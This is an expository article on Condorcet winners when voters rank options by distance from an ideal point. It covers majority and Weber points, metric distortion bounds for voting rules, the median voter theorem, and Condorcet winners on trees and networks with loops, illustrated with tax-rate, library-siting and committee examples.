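# Condorcet Winners When Voters Rank Options by Distance from an Ideal Point

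## Ideal points, distances and majority votes

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Spatial models, one branch of the theory, represent each option as a point in a space and each voter by the point that the voter would most like the group to choose. Voters prefer options closer to their own point. When a town chooses a site for a library, the points are physical locations. A parliament choosing a tax rate also fits the model, because rates lie on a line and a member who wants 20 per cent will usually prefer 25 per cent to 40.

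Suppose that voters compare the options two at a time by majority vote, each voting for the option closer to their ideal point. With arbitrary preferences, there is often no unbeaten option, meaning one that wins or ties all of these votes. Preferences based on distance have more structure, which in some spaces guarantees an unbeaten option. On a line, for instance, the middle voter's favourite is never beaten. In other spaces there is no such guarantee, and the questions become how often an unbeaten option exists and what majority voting can still guarantee without one.

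### Ideal points and distance-based preferences

A metric space is a set of options with a distance d(x, y) between every two of them. The distance must be the same in both directions, it must be zero only between an option and itself, and it must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. Driving times in a town with one-way streets fail the first condition, since the trip back may take longer than the trip out.

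Each voter has an ideal point, the option that the voter likes best, and prefers x to y exactly when x is closer to that point. If the distances are equal, the voter is indifferent. Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2021) use only these definitions to build their theory in *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*. Voters need only name an ideal point, because the distances determine the rest of their ranking.

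On the tax line, the distance between two rates is their difference. A voter whose ideal rate is 20 per cent prefers 25 to 14 and is indifferent between 15 and 25.

There is more than one reasonable way to measure distance on a town map. A voter might care about the straight-line distance from home to the library, or the number of blocks to walk along a grid of streets. Both distances satisfy the three conditions.

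The space can also consist of packages of answers to yes/no questions. Suppose a council must decide whether to build a pool, whether to widen a road and whether to close the market on Sundays. There are eight possible packages, and a natural distance between two of them is the number of questions on which they differ (the Hamming distance). A voter who wants yes, yes, no is at distance 1 from yes, no, no and at distance 3 from no, no, yes. Bulteau and colleagues treat the election of a committee in the same way, with one yes/no question for each candidate.

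### Condorcet winners and Condorcet's cycle

An option x beats an option y when more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x, so indifferent voters are not counted. A Condorcet winner, named after the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option. There can be at most one, because two of them would have to beat each other. A weak Condorcet winner is an option that no other option beats, though some may tie with it. There can be many weak Condorcet winners.

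Bulteau and colleagues use "Condorcet winner" for the strict form and regard the difference between the two forms as a matter of tie-breaking. De Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026), in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, use it for the weak form. From here on, "Condorcet winner" means the weak form, and "strict Condorcet winner" means an option that beats every rival outright.

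When a Condorcet winner is not strict, the reason is usually that the number of voters is even. Suppose one voter's ideal tax rate is 10 per cent and another's is 30. They split one against one over any two rates from 10 to 30, so every rate in that range is a Condorcet winner and none is a strict one. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that any electorate with an even number of voters on a line has such an interval of unbeaten points, unless its two middle ideal points coincide. With an odd number of voters, a tie can arise only if somebody is indifferent.

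In 1785 Condorcet showed that there may be no winner even in the weak sense. In an example with three voters, one ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and the third ranks c above a above b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

Distances can produce this cycle. If each voter is at distance 4 from their favourite among a, b and c, 5 from their second choice and 6 from their last, and every other distance between distinct points is 5, the triangle inequality holds because any two of these distances add up to more than 6. That space is artificial, but *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) proves that any set of rankings also arises in an ordinary coordinate space, under any of the usual distances, once the space has enough dimensions.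 Assuming only that preferences come from some distance therefore does not guarantee a Condorcet winner. A guarantee has to come from the particular space or from the rules about which of its points may be options.

### Two principles

Under the Condorcet principle, a group should choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Under the majority principle, a group should choose an option that is the ideal point of more than half the voters. The Condorcet principle implies the majority principle, because an option that more than half the voters like best beats every other option.

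The converse is false. Suppose that, of ten voters on the tax line, four have an ideal rate of 10 per cent, three of 20 and three of 30. No rate is the favourite of more than half the voters, so the majority principle allows any rate to win. Plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first choices, therefore respects the majority principle when it picks 10. But 20 beats 10 by six votes to four, 30 by seven to three, and every rate in between, so the Condorcet principle requires 20.

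Another argument for the more demanding principle starts from a requirement one might place on a voting rule, that withdrawing a losing option should not change the result. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* proves that a rule that always elects a strict Condorcet winner meets this requirement whenever such a winner exists, because the winner still beats every remaining rival. Plurality voting does not meet it in the tax example. If 30 is withdrawn, its three supporters move to 20, which then defeats 10 by six to four.

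### When all options are equally far apart

Plurality voting does much better in a different space. Suppose a school must choose an emblem from a heron, an otter and a bear. These options have no natural order, and the otter is not a compromise between the other two. The discrete metric, in which any two different options are at distance 1, suits such cases. It satisfies the triangle inequality because 1 is less than 1 + 1.

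There are again ten voters, four with their ideal point at the heron, three at the otter and three at the bear. A voter whose ideal point is the heron is at distance 0 from it and distance 1 from the otter and the bear, and so has no preference between those two. The pairwise votes are as follows.

| Contest | Votes for the animal named first | Votes for the other | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
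| Heron against otter | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Heron against bear | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Otter against bear | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The heron beats both rivals, so it is the strict Condorcet winner. First choices split exactly as they did on the tax line, but there the option with four supporters, 10 per cent, lost because the three voters at 30 per cent voted against it. The heron beats the otter because the three voters who want a bear don't prefer either one.

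The same argument works for any numbers. With the discrete metric, only voters whose ideal point is x or y prefer one of the two to the other, so every pairwise vote compares two first-choice totals. An option with the largest total therefore never loses a pairwise vote. Bulteau and colleagues conclude that plurality voting satisfies the Condorcet principle in this space. If the totals were 4, 4 and 2, the two leading options would tie and both would be Condorcet winners.

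*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* has a stricter definition, under which more than half of all voters, including indifferent ones, must prefer the winner to each rival. The heron, with four votes out of ten, does not meet it. Miller mentions both ways of counting and holds that they lead to essentially the same results in spatial models because indifference is rare. That is fair for a continuous line or plane, where a voter is equally far from two given options only by coincidence. With the discrete metric, indifference is normal, so the heron's victory depends on whether indifferent voters are counted.

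### Which distance, and which options

Two choices decide most of the results in this field, and one of them is the distance. When options have coordinates, three distances are common. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line. City-block distance is the sum of the coordinate differences. Largest-coordinate distance counts only the biggest of those differences. They can disagree about something as simple as which of three library sites is nearest to a single voter's home:

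| Site, in blocks from home | City-block | Euclidean | Largest-coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill: 10 north | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Station: 9 east, 3 north | 12 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Park: 7 east, 7 north | 14 | 9.9 | 7 |

The mill is nearest by city-block distance, the station by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and the park by largest-coordinate distance. If the coordinates are political issues instead of streets, each distance represents a way voters might combine their disagreements with a candidate. In De Azevedo and Hennebelle's interpretation, the disagreements simply add under city-block distance. Under Euclidean distance, one large disagreement weighs more than the same total spread over several issues. Under largest-coordinate distance, a voter considers only the issue of greatest disagreement.

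The other choice is which points can be candidates. Under free choice, anyone may propose any point in the space. Under a fixed list, only certain points are candidates, and a voter's ideal point need not be among them. De Azevedo and Hennebelle also study peer selection, in which the voters are the candidates, as when a neighbourhood association elects representatives from its residents.

A fixed list of options removes challengers, which makes it easier for an option to survive, but it may also remove the option that would have survived. Suppose three voters live at the corners of a triangle with sides of one kilometre. If the only candidate sites are the three corners, every contest ends one to one with one voter indifferent, as in the school emblem example, so all three corners are Condorcet winners. If any point on the map can be a site, each corner loses to the midpoint of the opposite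 side by two votes to one. That midpoint is half a kilometre from two of the voters, and the corner is one kilometre from both.

### Where the model comes from and what it assumes

The idea of measuring preference by distance came from economics. Hotelling (1929) analysed two sellers on a line whose customers pay for transport, and found that each has reason to set up close to the other. He called distance "only a figurative term" for many kinds of qualities, so two cider merchants standing side by side might differ only in the sourness of their cider. Hotelling thought the same tendency made the Republican and Democratic platforms alike, and he sketched an extension to two or more dimensions.

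Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, introduced majority voting to this field. In a 1948 article, described in Vlek's *Duncan Black* (2009), he looked for a motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority. He proved that the median voter's favourite is such a motion if preferences are single-peaked (explained below), and warned that otherwise there may be none. Condorcet had studied the problem earlier, but Black recalled in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1987, first published in 1958) that when he started he did not know the theory had a history. According to Igersheim's *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, a priority dispute between Black and Kenneth Arrow, whose general theory of social choice appeared in 1951, was never settled.

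In *Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs turned Hotelling's line into a political scale running from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. He argued that two parties meet in the middle only if the voters cluster there. When voters gather at both ends and extremists may abstain, the parties move apart. Suzuki and Vetta (2020), in *How Many Freemasons Are There?*, credit Downs with the formal development of the spatial model, whereas Miller traces it to Black. Miller's account fits the study of Condorcet winners better, since Downs asked where parties settle, not which option beats all others. Later authors extended the model from the line to Euclidean space and then to other distances on coordinates. Bulteau and colleagues allowed any metric space, including discrete ones such as the school's three emblems.

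Despite this generality, the model's main assumption is that voters with the same ideal point rank all options alike, which Black did not require. His voters had single-peaked preferences, so they preferred the closer of two options on the same side of their ideal point but could rank options on opposite sides either way. Two people who both want a tax rate of 20 per cent could therefore disagree about 10 and 30 per cent, because one fears cuts in services and the other fears a higher tax bill. With distance-based preferences, both must be indifferent between those two rates.

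Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge that ranking options by distance can misrepresent voters' preferences, especially when parts of an option depend on one another. Suppose a club votes on buying a projector and a screen. A member who wants both may well prefer buying neither to buying the projector alone, which is useless without a screen. The Hamming distance reverses that preference, because the projector alone differs from the ideal in one answer and buying neither differs in two. There are also rival accounts of how voters see the space of options. On the directional view, which Suzuki and Vetta mention, people look for a candidate on their side of an issue, and may prefer one who takes that side more strongly than they do to a lukewarm one whose position is closer to theirs. Researchers have debated distance and direction on philosophical and theoretical grounds, and have run experiments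 to test whether people's choices follow distance.

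## The majority principle and the smallest total distance

The Condorcet principle implies the majority principle, so no group has to choose between them. When voters rank options by distance from their ideal points, the option that more than half of them rank first also has the smallest total distance to those points, which is another reason to choose it.

### When more than half the voters agree

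A voter whose ideal point is x is at distance 0 from x and farther from every rival, so they vote for x. If more than half the voters have ideal point x, then x is the strict Condorcet winner. This holds under free choice and for any fixed list that contains x, and it does not require the triangle inequality. If exactly half the voters have ideal point x, a rival may tie with x but cannot beat it.

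A Weber point, named after the economist Alfred Weber, is an option with the smallest total distance to the voters' ideal points. If more than half of the voters share an ideal point x, then x is the only Weber point. To see why, suppose m of the n voters live at x, and the town considers moving its library from x to another place y. The move adds d(x, y) to the journey of each of these m voters. By the triangle inequality, anyone else's journey to x is at most their journey to y plus d(x, y), so the move saves them at most d(x, y). The total therefore rises by at least (2m − n) d(x, y), which is positive when m is more than half of n. If six of ten voters live at x and y is 5 kilometres away, the move adds at least 10 kilometres to the total, even if the other four live at y.

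Bulteau and colleagues prove the majority principle for the Weber point separately for budgets, rankings and committees. For rankings they use induction on the number of swaps that turn one ranking into another. The calculation above covers all three, since each is a metric space.

### Squared distances and the largest distance

A group could also minimise the total of the squared distances, which on a line selects the mean of the ideal points, or minimise the largest distance, which selects the point midway between the two extreme voters. Neither rule obeys the majority principle. With voters at 0, 0 and 1, minimising the total distance selects 0, which two of the three voters prefer to any other point, while the other two rules select 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

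| Choice | Position | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (Condorcet winner and Weber point) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Two of the three voters want 0, and 0 beats both of the other choices by two votes to one.

Bulteau and colleagues treat these rules as one family by raising each distance to a power p and minimising the sum. Setting p = 1 gives the Weber point and p = 2 gives the mean, while very large powers approach the rule that minimises the largest distance. With 100 voters at 0 and one at 1, every power above 1 moves the choice away from the point that 100 of the 101 voters prefer. The choice is 0 for p = 1, 1/101 for p = 2 and 1/11 for p = 3, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows.

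Minimizing the sum of squared distances can also go against the majority when the options do not lie on a line. Suppose two voters want a committee consisting of Ann alone and one wants Bo alone, and the distance between two committees is the number of people on whom they differ. Ann alone is at distances 0, 0 and 2 from the voters' ideal committees, and the squares add up to 4. Electing both, or electing nobody, is at distance 1 from each ideal, so the squares add up to 3. Both of these outcomes therefore have a smaller sum of squares than the committee that most voters want.

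These rules can still be worth using. A town placing an ambulance station may care most about the household with the longest wait. Bulteau and colleagues note that minimising the largest distance protects minorities, since it never disregards an outlier. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, describe the same tension between majority and minority in ordinary elections. Plurality voting obeys the majority principle. If each voter instead votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins, a large enough minority can block the candidate it likes least. They argue that the trade-off is sharp when each ballot names only one candidate.

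Choosing the mean also gives voters a reason to exaggerate. The voter at 1 in the table can move the mean from 1/3 to 1 by claiming an ideal point of 3. The median stays at 0 whatever that voter claims.

### When a voter comes round to the winner

Bulteau and colleagues call a rule monotone if a winning option w always remains among the winners when one voter's ideal point moves to w and all others stay put. It would be odd if this extra support made w lose.

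Choosing Condorcet winners is monotone in every metric space. If a voter's ideal point moves to a Condorcet winner w, that voter now prefers w to every rival, and nobody else's vote changes. In each pairwise vote, w therefore has at least as many supporters as before, and the rival has no more than before.

Choosing Weber points is monotone too. If a voter moves from v to a Weber point w, the total distance for w falls by d(v, w). The total for any other option y falls by d(v, y) − d(w, y), which is at most d(v, w) by the triangle inequality, so w still has the smallest total.

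The mean is not monotone. When the voter at 1 accepts the outcome of 1/3 and moves there, the mean drops to 1/9. If the voter then moves to 1/9, it drops to 1/27, and each further concession brings it closer to 0. Similarly, the midpoint of the extremes drops from 1/2 to 1/4 when the voter at 1 moves to 1/2.

Bulteau and colleagues also report that monotonicity can fail for Condorcet winners and Weber points, which contradicts the general arguments. One case is a line with an even number of voters, where they reason that monotonicity fails because there is no single median. In the example of two voters with ideal tax rates of 10 and 30 per cent, every rate from 10 to 30 is both a Weber point and a Condorcet winner. If the second voter moves to 20, the winning rates run from 10 to 20. This smaller range still includes 20, which is all that the definition requires. The paper also paraphrases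 monotonicity as requiring that the move not change the result, and on that stricter reading the even case does fail. Later, however, it describes Condorcet aggregation as monotone in all of its applications.

The other reported failure concerns the Weber point when voters divide a budget and distance is Euclidean. The paper's only counterexample is the hint "consider a triangle". If three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the Weber point is the centre, where the lines to any two corners meet at 120 degrees. If one voter moves to the centre, the three ideal points form a flatter triangle with a 120-degree angle there. The Weber point of a triangle with an angle that large is the corner at that angle, so the centre still wins. The Weber point also still wins after a voter moves to it in any other triangle whose angles are all below 120 degrees. If one angle is 120 degrees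 or more, the Weber point is already that corner, and a second voter who moves there creates a majority.

Tie-breaking accounts for part of the disagreement. The paper's summary table uses a "reduced" Weber rule, which takes the limit of the choices as the power falls to 1. When an interval of Weber points ties, this rule picks fewer of them. For voters at 10 and 30 it picks 20, by symmetry. If the voter at 30 moves to 20, it picks 15, so 20 no longer wins. The reduced rule is therefore not monotone, either on the line or for two voters dividing a budget. In the triangle the Weber point is unique, so the reduced rule makes no difference.

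### How much farther voters may have to travel

On a line, the Condorcet winners are exactly the Weber points. *Outcomes of voting and planning in single facility location problems* (1985) shows that the two also coincide on some networks. *Continuous Location Theory Under Majority Rule* proves that in the plane, with finitely many voters, every Condorcet winner is a Weber point. Elsewhere the two can differ, especially when voters choose from a fixed list of options, but a Condorcet winner's total distance to the voters is never more than three times the smallest possible.

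To prove this, let c be a Condorcet winner, o a Weber point, n the number of voters and T the total distance to o.

1. At least half the voters are no farther from c than from o. Otherwise more than half would prefer o, and o would beat c.
2. For each voter v in this group, the distance from c to o is at most d(c, v) + d(v, o), which is at most 2d(v, o). The group has at least n/2 members and its distances to o add up to at most T, so its average distance to o is at most 2T/n. Hence d(c, o) is at most 4T/n.
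3. Choosing c instead of o costs nobody in this group anything. Each of the others, of whom there are at most n/2, travels at most d(c, o) farther. The total for c is therefore at most T + (n/2)(4T/n) = 3T.

Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, generalizes the argument. If c gets at least a share s of the voters in every pairwise vote, the factor is at most 2/s − 1. This bound is 3 when s is one half and 2 when s is two thirds. If c loses some votes but always gets at least a third of the voters, the bound is 5.

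The limit of 3 cannot be lowered in general. Suppose a town can put its library at either Hill or Quay, two kilometres apart on a straight road. Fifty voters live at Quay. Another fifty live at one point on the road, 990 metres from Hill and 1,010 metres from Quay. The vote is 50 to 50, so Hill is a Condorcet winner. The total distance is 149.5 kilometres to Hill and 50.5 to Quay, a ratio of 2.96. With one more voter at that point on the road, Hill wins 51 to 50, and the ratio is still 2.92.

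Moving the people on the road closer to the halfway point brings the ratio as close to 3 as one likes. At the halfway point the ratio is exactly 3, but those voters are then indifferent, and Quay beats Hill by 50 votes to none. The ratio therefore reaches 3 only if the indifferent voters still rank Hill first.

The example also depends on the fixed list. If the town could build anywhere on the road, Hill would lose to a site nearer Quay. Researchers had already established the limit of 3 for networks, and *Comparison of Condorcet and Weber solutions on a plane* (Menezes and Huang, 2016) puts the ratio below 2 for the plane. The limit of 2 cannot apply to fixed lists, since Hill and Quay could be two points in a plane.

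Typical losses seem to be much smaller than the worst case. Drezner and Menezes (2016) found in extensive experiments in the plane that the total distance at the location chosen by voting was very close to the minimum. *Democratic elections and centralized decisions* (Menezes, da Silveira and Drezner, 2016) considered candidates that differed on many dimensions and used several kinds of distance to combine them. The Condorcet winner, when one existed, could also perform very well on total distance in those experiments.

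When there is no Condorcet winner, a group might choose the option with the fewest voters preferring its strongest rival. According to *How bad can a voting locating be* (1986), this option's average distance to voters can reach n − 1 times the minimum on general networks. On cacti, networks where no two loops share a stretch of road, it is at most twice the minimum.

### Rules that see only rankings

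Finding a Weber point requires the distances, but an ordinary ballot contains only a ranking, so a group cannot always identify the option with the smallest total distance. Researchers use metric distortion to measure how far a voting rule can fall short. It is the largest possible ratio of the elected candidate's total distance to the smallest total distance of any candidate on a fixed list, over all sets of ballots and all distances that fit them.

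For rules that always name a single winner, the best possible guarantee is that the winner's total distance from the voters is at most 3 times the smallest total distance. Suppose there are two candidates and two voters, one ranking a first and the other ranking b first. If the rule elects a, the second voter may be at b and the first exactly halfway between the candidates, which makes the total distance to a 3 times the total distance to b. If the rule elects b, the mirror image gives the same ratio. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) specify in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a voter equally far from both candidates may rank them either way, so the ratio here is exactly 3.

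A Condorcet winner therefore already has the best guarantee that any such rule can offer. It was harder to match this guarantee in elections without a Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise votes, has a guarantee of 5. Kizilkaya and Kempe describe how later work improved this to about 4.24 and then, in 2020, to 3. Their own simple rule, Plurality Veto, also achieves 3. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate with points wins.

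Plurality Veto can pass over a Condorcet winner. Take the ten voters from the tax example, four at 10 per cent, three at 20 and three at 30, with only those rates as candidates. Suppose the voters at 20, who are equally far from 10 and 30, rank 30 last and go first. They remove all three of its points. The voters at 10 then remove all three points from 20, so 10 wins, although 20 is the Condorcet winner. The total distance is 90 for 10 and 70 for 20, a ratio of about 1.3, well within the factor of 3.

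A randomized rule can achieve a distortion below 3. In the election with two voters, tossing a coin between the candidates gives an expected ratio of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and no lottery can guarantee less, because the distances may favour the candidate less likely to be chosen. Electing the favourite of a randomly chosen voter has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, which approaches 3 in large elections. Charikar and colleagues (2023) were the first to get below 3 by a fixed amount, with a guarantee of 2.753 in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*. During 2026 the figure fell to 2.5, then to 2.1441 in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026), and then to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026).

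| Kind of rule | Best proven guarantee | No rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| One certain winner | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery over any number of candidates | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |
| Lottery over two candidates | Slightly below 3 | 7/3 |

Cai and colleagues build their rule from a game. One player chooses a probability for each candidate and draws k candidates at random with those probabilities. The other player names a challenger. A randomly chosen voter then picks a favourite from these k + 1 candidates. The first player's equilibrium probabilities form a lottery, from which the rule draws a single winner. The rule behind the figure of 2.1248 uses a more general version of this game, and the main ideas for analysing it came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

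With k = 1, the game reduces to a pairwise vote between the two players' candidates. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the lottery always elects it, because any other lottery would lose to it on average. The distortion is 3. With k = 2, the distortion falls to 7/3, but the Condorcet winner is no longer certain to win. In the 51 to 50 election between Hill and Quay, the lottery elects Hill only about 51 per cent of the time, and the expected total distance is just under twice the minimum.

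The vote between Hill and Quay shows that any rule that always elects a strict Condorcet winner has a distortion of at least 3. The same is true of any rule that always elects the candidate whom more than half the ballots rank first, since with two candidates the two requirements are the same. This is consistent with the proof that the majority principle and the smallest total distance agree, because that proof assumes that more than half the voters have their ideal point at the winning option itself. The majority for Hill lives almost a kilometre from Hill, but their rankings look the same as they would if they lived there.

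Seddighin and Seddighin give a formula for a lottery between a candidate who is first on a share r of the ballots and one other candidate. Its distortion is at most 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²). When r is 60 per cent, this bound is about 2.05, but the majority's favourite loses roughly one time in five.

All these figures refer to the total distance. An option's median distance is the radius around it that takes in just over half the voters. A Condorcet winner's median distance is also at most 3 times that of any rival. If more than half the voters are within a distance M of a rival o, at least one of them is no farther from the Condorcet winner c than from o. So c and o are at most 2M apart, and all the voters within M of o are within 3M of c. Kizilkaya and Kempe show that no rule that picks its winner without randomness can guarantee a ratio below 5 for the median distance. The elections that force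 the ratio up to 5 therefore have no Condorcet winner.

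## Lines and networks

When any point on a line can be chosen, a Condorcet winner always exists. Nearly the same proof works for road networks without loops, but a winner is no longer guaranteed if the network has even one loop.

### The median voter theorem

By Black's median voter theorem, every median point on a line is a Condorcet winner. The proof is short for distance-based preferences.

Suppose the number of voters n is odd, and let m be the middle ideal point. For any point y to the right of m, the middle voter and everyone to the left of that voter are closer to m than to y. These (n + 1)/2 voters are a majority, so m beats y. By symmetry, m also beats every point to its left, so it is the strict Condorcet winner.

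If five council members want tax rates of 12, 15, 22, 30 and 45 per cent, the median is 22. It beats a proposal of 25 with the votes of the members who want 12, 15 and 22, and it beats 20 with the votes of those who want 22, 30 and 45.

With an even number of voters there are two middle ideal points, a and b. Let m be any point from a to b. Half the voters have ideal points at a or to its left, and they prefer m to anything on its right. The other half have ideal points at b or to its right, and they prefer m to anything on its left. A rival can therefore tie with m but not beat it. A point to the right of b loses to b, because at least n/2 + 1 voters have ideal points at b or to its left, and they all prefer b. Similarly, a point to the left of a loses to a. The Condorcet winners are therefore exactly the points from a to b. If the member at 45 leaves the council, the winners are the rates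 from 15 to 22.

When the number of voters is odd, the middle voter also settles votes between other options. If that voter is closer to x than to y, and x is to the left of y, then everyone to the left of the middle voter is also closer to x, so x wins. Majority votes on a line therefore cannot form a cycle. In the foreword to a draft book by Puppe and Slinko (2025), Hervé Moulin presents single-peaked preferences as the case in which the difficulty that troubled Condorcet and Arrow disappears.

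### Networks without loops

A road network is a tree if there is exactly one route between any two places. A line is the simplest example. Voters may live anywhere on the roads, the town may put its library anywhere on them, and distance is the length of the route.

Removing a point z from a tree splits it into branches, and z is a separator if no branch contains more than half the voters. Every tree has a separator. A search can find one by starting anywhere and moving into any branch that contains more than half the voters, until no branch ahead does. The search never needs to turn back, because the branch behind always contains fewer than half. Filtser and Filtser (2020), in *Plurality in Spatial Voting Games with Constant β*, trace the existence of separators to an 1869 paper by Camille Jordan.

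A separator z, a point whose removal leaves no branch with more than half the voters, is a Condorcet winner. Any rival y lies in one of the branches, and every path to y from a voter outside that branch goes through z. Those voters are at least half the electorate, and each is closer to z than to y by the distance between z and y.

The point z is also a Weber point, meaning that it minimizes the total length of the journeys. As in the case where a majority shares an ideal point, moving the library from z to y adds d(z, y) to at least half the journeys and shortens each of the others by at most d(z, y), so the total cannot fall.

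On a tree, a point x that is not a separator is neither a Condorcet winner nor a Weber point. More than half the voters have ideal points in one of the branches at x, and a short enough step into that branch brings each of them closer by the length of the step. The new point beats x and has a smaller total distance. So on a tree the separators, the Condorcet winners and the Weber points are the same points. Buechel (2014), in *Condorcet winners on median spaces*, credits Wendell and McKelvey (1981) with the result that Condorcet winners and Weber points coincide on trees.

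Suppose three roads meet at a junction and nine voters live along them. Four live on the north road, 1, 3, 4 and 6 kilometres from the junction. Three live on the east road, at 2, 2 and 5 kilometres, and two on the south road, at 3 and 8. No road has more than four of the nine voters, so the junction is a separator. It wins against a site 1 kilometre along any of the roads:

| Site | Votes for it | Votes for the junction | Total distance (km) |
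|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | – | – | 34 |
| 1 km north | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 km east | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| 1 km south | 2 | 7 | 39 |

Each total exceeds 34 by the margin of defeat, because moving the library by 1 kilometre makes every journey 1 kilometre longer or shorter.

If one of the voters living 2 kilometres east moves to a point 10 kilometres out on the north road, that road has five of the nine voters, and the site 1 kilometre north beats the junction by five votes to four. That site is the new separator, with one voter living there, four farther out and four on the junction side. The outcome would be the same if the voter had moved 100 kilometres out, because only the number of voters in each branch matters.

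If instead the voter 5 kilometres east leaves town, exactly half of the remaining eight voters are on the north road, so every site from the junction to 1 kilometre north is a Condorcet winner.

The agreement between votes and total distance also matters in network analysis, where closeness centrality, one of the oldest measures for ranking nodes, ranks a node higher the smaller its total distance to the others. *Closeness Centrality via the Condorcet Principle* (Skibski, 2021) treats every node as both a voter and a candidate. A tree then has either a strict Condorcet winner or two neighbouring nodes that tie with each other and beat all the rest. Closeness centrality always ranks the winner or the pair first, while PageRank and counting a node's neighbours do not always do so.

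The only other classic measure that succeeds replaces distance with the expected number of steps a random walker needs to reach the node. Suppose a road joins u and v in a tree of n nodes, with s nodes on u's side and t on v's side. Summed over all starting nodes, the distance to v exceeds the distance to u by s − t, and the expected number of steps to v exceeds the number to u by (s − t)(2n − 1). The two measures therefore rank the nodes of a tree identically.

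### What a loop does

Suppose the only road is a ring 12 kilometres long, with voters at 0, 4 and 8 kilometres. A library at 0 loses to one at 6, because the voters at 4 and 8 are each 2 kilometres from the library at 6 and 4 kilometres from the one at 0.

The voting can continue from there. Site 4 beats 6, 10 beats 4, 8 beats 10, 2 beats 8, and 0 beats 2, each by two to one, so after six votes the library is back where it started.

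No other site does better. If the library is 1 kilometre from the voter at 0, on the side towards 4, it loses to a site at 5.5, which is 1.5 kilometres from the voter at 4 instead of 3, and 2.5 from the voter at 8 instead of 5. By symmetry, we can assume that the library is at a point a between 0 and 2. The site at 6 − a/2 is then exactly half as far from the other two voters. The argument for trees fails on a ring because removing one point leaves a single branch containing everybody else.

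Filtser and Filtser prove that every network with a loop has this problem if candidates can be anywhere along the roads. They place three voters at equal distances around the network's shortest loop. Their theorem covers more than existence, which a short argument can prove. Let L be the distance between neighbouring voters, and let p be any proposed site.

1. At least one of the three arcs between neighbouring voters does not contain p.
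2. The distances from p to the two voters at the ends of that arc add up to more than L. Otherwise there would be a second route between them, by way of p, no longer than L. Together with the arc it would contain a loop of length at most 2L, but the shortest loop has length 3L.
3. Since the arc is only L long, some point on it is closer to both of these voters than p is. That point beats p.

Under free choice, then, trees are the only networks that guarantee a Condorcet winner for every electorate.

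An electorate on a network with loops may still have a Condorcet winner, because the proof that a separator wins holds even when the branches contain loops. Suppose the ring road meets a straight road at one junction, and four more voters live along the straight road. The home of the one nearest the junction has three voters on each side, so it is the strict Condorcet winner, whatever the voters on the ring would have chosen among themselves. *Algorithms for Voting and Competitive Location on a Network* gives methods for finding the winners on a given network, including those part of the way along a road.

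### When only the nodes are candidates

If the library on the ring road must go next to one of the three voters' homes, every vote ends in a tie, as it does when the only sites are the corners of an equilateral triangle. All three sites are so Condorcet winners, as they would be on any network of three nodes joined by three roads of equal length.

Limiting the options to a shorter list may still leave no Condorcet winner. Suppose the library may go at any of six bus stops, 2 kilometres apart, starting at 0. The cycle of six votes above includes all six stops, so each loses to another.

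With three voters, a node is the strict Condorcet winner if it is the only node that lies on a shortest route between every pair of voters. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) proves this for networks whose roads are all the same length. Let m be such a node and m′ any other node. For any two voters, the distances to m add up to the shortest distance between them, so their distances to m′ cannot add up to less. If one voter is closer to m′ than to m, each of the other two must be farther from m′ by at least as much, and m wins by two votes to one. If no voter is closer to m′, then m′ can tie only when all three are as far from it as from m. But m′ would then also lie on shortest routes between all three pairs, which contradicts m being the only such node. The test does not apply to the ring with six stops, because the routes between the voters have no stop in common.

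Votes and total distance still agree about neighbouring nodes. When all roads have the same length, moving the library from one node to the next changes each journey by at most one road, so the change in the total, counted in roads, equals the margin of the vote. Skibski shows that this holds on every such network, with or without loops. On the ring, the stop at 0 beats the stop at 2 and has the smaller total, 8 kilometres against 10. Votes and total distance can disagree about longer moves. Moving the library from 0 to 6 shortens two voters' journeys by 2 kilometres each and lengthens the third's by 6, so the move wins the vote but raises the total. Hansen, Thisse and Wendell (1986), in *Equivalence of Solutions to Network Location Problems*, prove that voting and total distance have the same overall solution on networks that are symmetric around a point. On more general networks they agree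 only about local solutions.

The same question arises when two shops, like Hotelling's sellers, each choose a node to attract as many customers as possible. A shop can always get half the customers by choosing the same node as its rival, so neither has a reason to move exactly when both are at Condorcet winners. Gur, Saban and Stier-Moses (2011) use this in *The Competitive Facility Location Problem in a Duopoly* to determine which networks have such an equilibrium. They divide a network into blocks, which are parts that no single node's removal can disconnect. The blocks fit together like a tree, and any Condorcet winner must lie in a central one. If the central block is a loop, a winner exists exactly when one node on the loop has enough voters, and the winner is then a Weber point.

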